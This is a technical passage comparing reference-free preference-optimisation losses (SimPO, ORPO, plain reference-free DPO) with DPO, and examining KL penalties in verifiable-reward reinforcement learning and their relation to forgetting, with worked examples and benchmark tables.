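Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and reward a response for its average log-probability per token. Their loss multiplies the preferred response's lead in this average by β, subtracts a target margin γ and applies −log σ to the result. They argue that the training reward should match how the model generates text, which doesn't involve a reference model. In their DPO runs, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly were ranked the other way by average log-probability. SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with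 an ordinary DPO implementation.

With the target margin, the fitted probability of the label reaches one half only when the preferred response leads by γ/β nats per token. The slope of the loss is still half its maximum at that point and fades only gradually beyond it, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the loss as widening the lead only until then. The paper objects that widening the lead raises the model's confidence whether or not the preferred response is true, which is a fair warning about any loss that assumes its labels are correct.

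Without a reference, the pairs that the starting model ranks most wrongly have to move the most. For example, suppose two 300-token responses have average log-probabilities per token of −1.2 for the preferred one and −0.7 for the rejected one. DPO at β = 0.1 saturates once the gap between their total log-probabilities has changed by 50 nats, with the preferred response still 100 nats behind. SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 has to change the gap by 300 nats just to reach its target lead of 0.5 nats per token, so it does far more damage if the label is wrong.

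SimPO has no reference model, so other things have to limit how far the trained model drifts. The length average stops the model from inflating the probability of long responses. A moderate γ also helps, but raising it further lowers the probability of the preferred responses and eventually makes the text degenerate. Meng and colleagues attribute the remaining restraint to a small learning rate, varied training prompts and the general robustness of language models. They report a reasonably small KL divergence, but they measured it on the dataset's preferred responses, which can miss probability that has moved to other responses. They also acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

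ORPO, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a likelihood term instead. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability, roughly the model's typical probability per token. The loss is

−log p_w − c · log σ(log(p_w/(1 − p_w)) − log(p_l/(1 − p_l)))

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, and c weights the preference term, which *RainbowPO* (2024) connects to SimPO. The difference in log-odds is at least 1/(1 − p_l) times the difference in average log-probability, so ORPO's preference loss is never larger than a SimPO loss with γ = 0 and β = 1/(1 − p_l). For a rejected response with p_l = 0.5, this β is 2, which is close to the values people use in SimPO.

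### The hidden uniform reference

Removing the reference from DPO without adding anything gives

−log σ(β · (log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)))

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + λ · H(π), where H(π) = −E[log π(y | x)]

The solution is proportional to exp(r/λ), with no reference probability multiplying it. Solving for r and taking the difference between two responses gives λ · (log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)), and substituting this into the annotator model gives the loss above, as in the derivation of DPO. If there are N possible responses, the entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over them. The loss therefore has an implicit reference that assigns every response the same probability.

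Maximum-entropy training in effect uses a uniform reference model, which is a poor model to stay close to. Suppose a prompt has a good answer with reward 2, an adequate one with reward 1, and 98 nonsense strings with reward 0. At λ = 0.5, the maximum-entropy optimum produces nonsense 61% of the time. If a fluent reference model instead gives the nonsense strings a total probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the two answers, the optimum under a KL penalty with the same λ produces nonsense 0.03% of the time.

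Real training doesn't collapse this way because it starts from a fluent model and stops long before the optimum. Reference-free methods still depend on the starting model, through the optimiser rather than the loss. This is a weaker safeguard, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* found that runs with an entropy bonus were fragile, while runs with a KL penalty were not. The proof covers only the plain loss. SimPO's length averaging breaks the correspondence because log Z(x) no longer cancels between responses of different lengths.

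### Whether dropping the reference helps

Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method and tried β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | SimPO without length average | SimPO with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 30.9 |
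| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 | – | – |

SimPO's lead over DPO is 3.8 to 6.4 points. Poor tuning of β can't easily explain the lead for Mistral-7B, because the search included 0.01, the best value for that model in the sweep by Liu and colleagues.

ORPO's reported advantage is much weaker. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, against 13.4 for Zephyr, a DPO model trained at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues reversed the order by reaching 16.25 with DPO at β = 0.01 from the same starting model. Both differences are close to the standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither ranking is reliable on its own. But tuned DPO beats ORPO in all four rows of the table above, which supports the reversal.

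The table also suggests that SimPO's performance comes mostly from the length average rather than the missing reference. Without the length average, SimPO falls well below DPO. Liu and colleagues found the same for the plain reference-free loss, which scored 12.84 at its best and produced answers of 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO. Its best β was 100, at which the loss on a pair saturates almost as soon as the model ranks the pair correctly. This limits how far the model moves in a different way.

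A fair test would average over length in DPO too, while keeping the reference model. The Tülu 3 team ran this test, and only length-normalised DPO improved on their starting checkpoint overall. For now, there is a better case for averaging over length than for discarding the reference model, unless memory is the main constraint.

### Rewards that a program can check

A similar dispute has arisen in reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward, such as 1 or 0. Many recipes set the KL coefficient, λ, to zero in this kind of training.

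A checkable reward removes the main argument for penalising divergence from the reference model. A learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference, but a correct sum is still correct however unusual the text around it. A reward between 0 and 1 also can't have a heavy tail. A checker may still accept a lucky guess or a faulty program that passes incomplete tests.

The necessary divergence is also small. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the nearest policy that always solves it keeps only the correct solutions, in their original proportions, and has a divergence of log(1/p) from the reference. For p = 10% this is 2.3 nats. At λ = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0023, far smaller than the reward gain of 0.9.

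In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied λ for their algorithm, which penalises wrong answers more strongly than it rewards right ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems and measured the percentage of problems it solved in one attempt.

| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| Olympiad | 38.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
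| AIME 2025 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.1 |

Setting λ = 0 gave the best score on every test, at most 1.6 points above λ = 0.001. The necessary divergence incurs a negligible penalty, so the difference more likely comes from how the penalty slows or redirects the updates. The result covers one model and one algorithm, and Xu and colleagues expect PPO and GRPO to depend more on the penalty. They also saw performance decline noticeably at λ = 0 when training continued for hundreds of gradient steps.

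Setting λ = 0 may reduce the variety of solutions. All policies that always answer correctly then have the same objective value, even if they give only one solution to each problem. Among these policies, any positive λ favours the one that keeps the reference model's correct solutions in their original proportions. Researchers test for lost variety by giving the model 256 attempts at each problem. On MATH, the model solved 96.7% of problems this way before training, 94.7% after GRPO, and 92.3% after REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that Xu and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. But their own method reached 96.6% at λ = 0, and adding a small penalty did not improve on that. How the algorithm weights right and wrong answers seems to matter more here than the penalty.

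### KL and forgetting

The remaining argument for staying close to the starting model is that a reward for mathematics doesn't measure the model's other abilities. Keeping the KL divergence small does limit forgetting. If the average divergence on the prompts of an old task is K nats per sequence, Pinsker's inequality implies that accuracy on that task can't change by more than √(K/2). The limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 100 points, which rules out no change in accuracy. A large divergence therefore allows forgetting but doesn't make it inevitable.

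The measured divergence from the reference model depends on the prompts used. A penalty applied during mathematics training restrains the model on mathematics prompts. Divergence on those prompts can be small while answers to medical questions change a great deal, or the reverse.

Having a reference in the loss does not guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities. Meng and colleagues tested their models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K after preference training on general chat data. In the Mistral-7B base setting, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.8% with DPO and 22.2% with SimPO, but rose to 42.2% with ORPO, which they credit to ORPO's likelihood term. In the instruct setting, accuracy started at 40.5% and fell to 36.9% with ORPO and 35.3% with SimPO, but stayed at 40.3% with DPO. No choice of reference preserved accuracy best in both settings, so a team that wants to preserve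 an ability has to test it directly. The team can also measure KL on prompts for that ability to see whether the model is drifting on them.
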